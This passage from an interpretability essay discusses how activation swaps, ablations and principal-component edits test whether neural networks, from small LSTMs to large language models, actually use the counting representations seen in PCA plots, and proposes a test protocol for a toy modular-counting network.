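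A random plane is another useful control, but in 64 dimensions it holds so little of the variance that swapping within it hardly changes the activation. The comparison is fairer if the random-plane swap is rescaled so that both swaps move the activation by the same distance.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) show in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* that a visible correlation can be misleading without a test that intervenes on the activations. Their networks saw between 1 and 20 tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely followed the count. When Grant and colleagues swapped the values of both units between sequences, the network gave the response required by the swapped count in only 39.9 percent of trials. Swaps along a single direction trained for this purpose succeeded in 82.6 percent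 of trials for an LSTM of the same size.

Trained directions can fit more than one account of a network. Some of Grant and colleagues' networks, which used the same token for the items and the responses, matched two programs in over 95 percent of trials. One program keeps a single counter that goes up and then down, and the other counts items and responses separately. The single counter is the difference between the two counts, so a flexible linear map can convert one description into the other. On the ring of five, the same ambiguity would arise between storing u and d separately and storing only u − d. When Grant and colleagues allowed only rotations, neither program fitted these networks well. They conclude that one can recover and manipulate a count in these networks, but they do not conclude that the networks store it as a separate variable.

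A failed swap is also hard to interpret in a transformer, because later layers can collect the same information again from other positions. Grant and colleagues found that their shallow transformers did something like this, recomputing the count from the input tokens at each step instead of carrying a running count forward.

### Dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a successful swap can also mislead, because the swapped direction may mix two others. One carries the answer, but later layers don't use it. The other is dormant, meaning that activations don't vary along it on ordinary inputs, though changing it affects the output.

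Suppose a position holds two numbers, (a, b). On ordinary inputs, a is 1 or −1 depending on the answer, and b is always 0. Later layers read only b, so the network must get its answer from another position. An experimenter now replaces the target's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the source's, which changes the target from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) when the source is (1, 0). Later layers then read 1 instead of the usual 0, so the output may well change to the source's answer. The experimenter would conclude that the network uses the diagonal, although this position normally plays no part in the answer.

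One reply is that almost any direction splits into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, so finding such a split doesn't discredit a swap. The swap's validity depends on whether the part that affects later layers also varies with the answer on ordinary inputs.

Principal components have some protection against this problem. If the activations don't vary at all along a direction n, then $n^{\top}Cn = 0$, and since no direction has negative variance, $Cn = 0$. For a component w with eigenvalue λ > 0, it follows that

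$$\lambda\,(w\cdot n) = w^{\top} C n = 0$$

so w is perpendicular to n. A plotted component therefore can't contain a completely dormant direction. In the example, the first principal component is simply a, and swapping it correctly has no effect. The protection is incomplete, because a direction with a little variance can still enter, and so can one that is dormant only on other inputs. Directions trained to change the output, like those of Grant and colleagues, don't have it at all.

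### Interventions in language models that count

The line-break study comes closest to testing what its plots show. Its researchers averaged Haiku's activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150, and the first six components held 95 percent of the variance of these averages. When they removed the leading components at one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size, which is a weak control because a random subspace with so few dimensions holds very little of the variance in a large model.

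The researchers' second intervention is more convincing because it changes the count instead of deleting it. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one, in three adjacent layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six components was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. So the model uses this subspace, though perhaps not only for counting. The researchers warn that a PCA subspace may also carry unrelated features, but argue that this is less likely here because the count is present at nearly every token.

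The researchers also ran a test that a plot of the counting curve alone wouldn't have suggested. Some of the heads that measure line length normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting this marker into ordinary prose should therefore disturb the count, and it did disrupt the predicted line break. The researchers then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had only a moderate effect, and the effect was larger when the insertion drew more of these heads' attention.

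Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found similar curves in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In their PCA plot, the keys and queries of three attention heads form two matching curves, one for the target length and one for the current position. They also gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by the start of a third. At the closing marks of the first two strings, they replaced the activations with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, so these activations clearly carry the length. But they replaced whole activations and didn't test the plotted components separately, so the evidence that the model uses the curves is indirect.

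Most of the interventions by Shan and colleagues also act on whole activations or attention heads. Without the written list, switching off 32 heads that attend to many records changed Qwen's answers by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count, compared with 4.0 percent for random heads from the same layers. Switching off six such heads in Gemma changed its answers by 24.7 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for random heads.

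They also replaced the entire activation at the answer position after the last layer, and the model gave the source's count in 23 of 24 cases for Qwen and 26 of 26 for Gemma. This is unsurprising because the next-token prediction depends only on that activation. They tested the plot more directly by removing the first three principal directions of the average activations for each count. In late layers, this caused more errors than removing a change of nearly the same size in other directions, which is a better control than removing a random subspace.

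With the written list, Shan and colleagues moved activations from one item to the item before it. A model that uses these activations to keep its place in the list should then skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when each item received its own activations again. In nearly all the successful trials, the models then continued in the right order. The lists contained no numbers, so the models can't have read their place from numbers in the text. But Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the activations also contained the record's content, and the models may have continued from that record in the text without using a count.

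In an earlier study, *InversionView* (2024), Huang, Panwar and colleagues show how the choice of source inputs can hide part of a mechanism. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, and it reached 99.53 percent accuracy. They then trained a second network to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation as a given input. The activation encodes whatever these inputs have in common. In one example, strings with three and four copies of the letter were about equally close in activation after the first attention step. After the feed-forward part, only strings with three copies remained close.

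To confirm this, Huang and colleagues replaced attention outputs with those from a string that differed in one character. The whole effect on the answer passed through a single route, from the letter in the first layer to the final colon in the second. When they used source strings that could differ in everything, including length, they found that the network also relied on positions, which the first test had not revealed.

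For the Cycle Navigation network at length 20, one can list the 231 count triples and see which have nearly the same activation, without a second network to generate similar inputs.

### A protocol for Cycle Navigation

These tests could settle whether the Cycle Navigation network averages its moves and then reduces the difference modulo 5. The network very likely has no position codes, and if so, it almost certainly does average the moves. Shuffling the moves in a string would confirm that the network ignores their order.

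To study the reduction, the experimenter first has to find a layer after which the readout position no longer needs information from other positions. She can test a layer by replacing the attention outputs of all later layers at the readout position with their averages over strings of the same length. If the network still answers correctly, the readout position already holds enough information at that layer. Changes at an earlier layer are harder to interpret, because the network may restore the original count from other positions.

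Exchanging class averages, as in the line-break study, can't show whether a layer stores the difference or the remainder. Suppose an experimenter takes a string with difference 7, whose answer is 2. She subtracts the average activation for difference 2 and adds the average for difference −2, whose answer is 3. If the layer stores remainders, the new answer should be 3. If it stores differences on a straight line, the edit changes the difference from 7 to 3, so the answer should also be 3.

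Taking a double step distinguishes a straight line of differences from a circle or a simplex. The experimenter starts with the activation for a string with difference 0 and adds twice the change that leads from difference 0 to difference 1. If the differences lie on a straight line, this gives the activation for difference 2, so the network should output 2. If the five classes form a circle or a simplex, the new activation overshoots class 1 but still gives it the highest score, so the network should output 1.

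Finally, she can swap components at a layer where the double step gives 1. Five equidistant clusters need four dimensions, so she should swap the first four components as well as the plotted two. For strings of 20 moves, the results would mean the following:

| Test | Supports "averages, then reduces modulo 5" | Speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the moves | The readout activation stays the same | The activation changes, so the network uses order |
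| Probe on unseen differences | About 20% after the first attention step, near 100% in a later layer | Accuracy stays low even after the last layer, so equal remainders have no common representation |
| Double step | Answer 2 in an early layer, answer 1 in a later one | No consistent answer, so the network may have memorised separate regions |
| Swap four components | The answer follows the source, but not with equally large random changes | The answer follows the source only when the remaining components move |

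The last result would be stronger evidence against the plot than against the hypothesis, because the network could compute the remainder along low-variance directions.

A good account of the network should also predict its mistakes on longer strings. If the network fails because the dots are too crowded, strings with equally many increases and decreases should fail about as often as others. If it fails because it misestimates the length, it multiplies the difference between increases and decreases by the wrong factor. Balanced strings should then stay correct, because their difference is zero, and errors should become more frequent as the difference moves away from zero.
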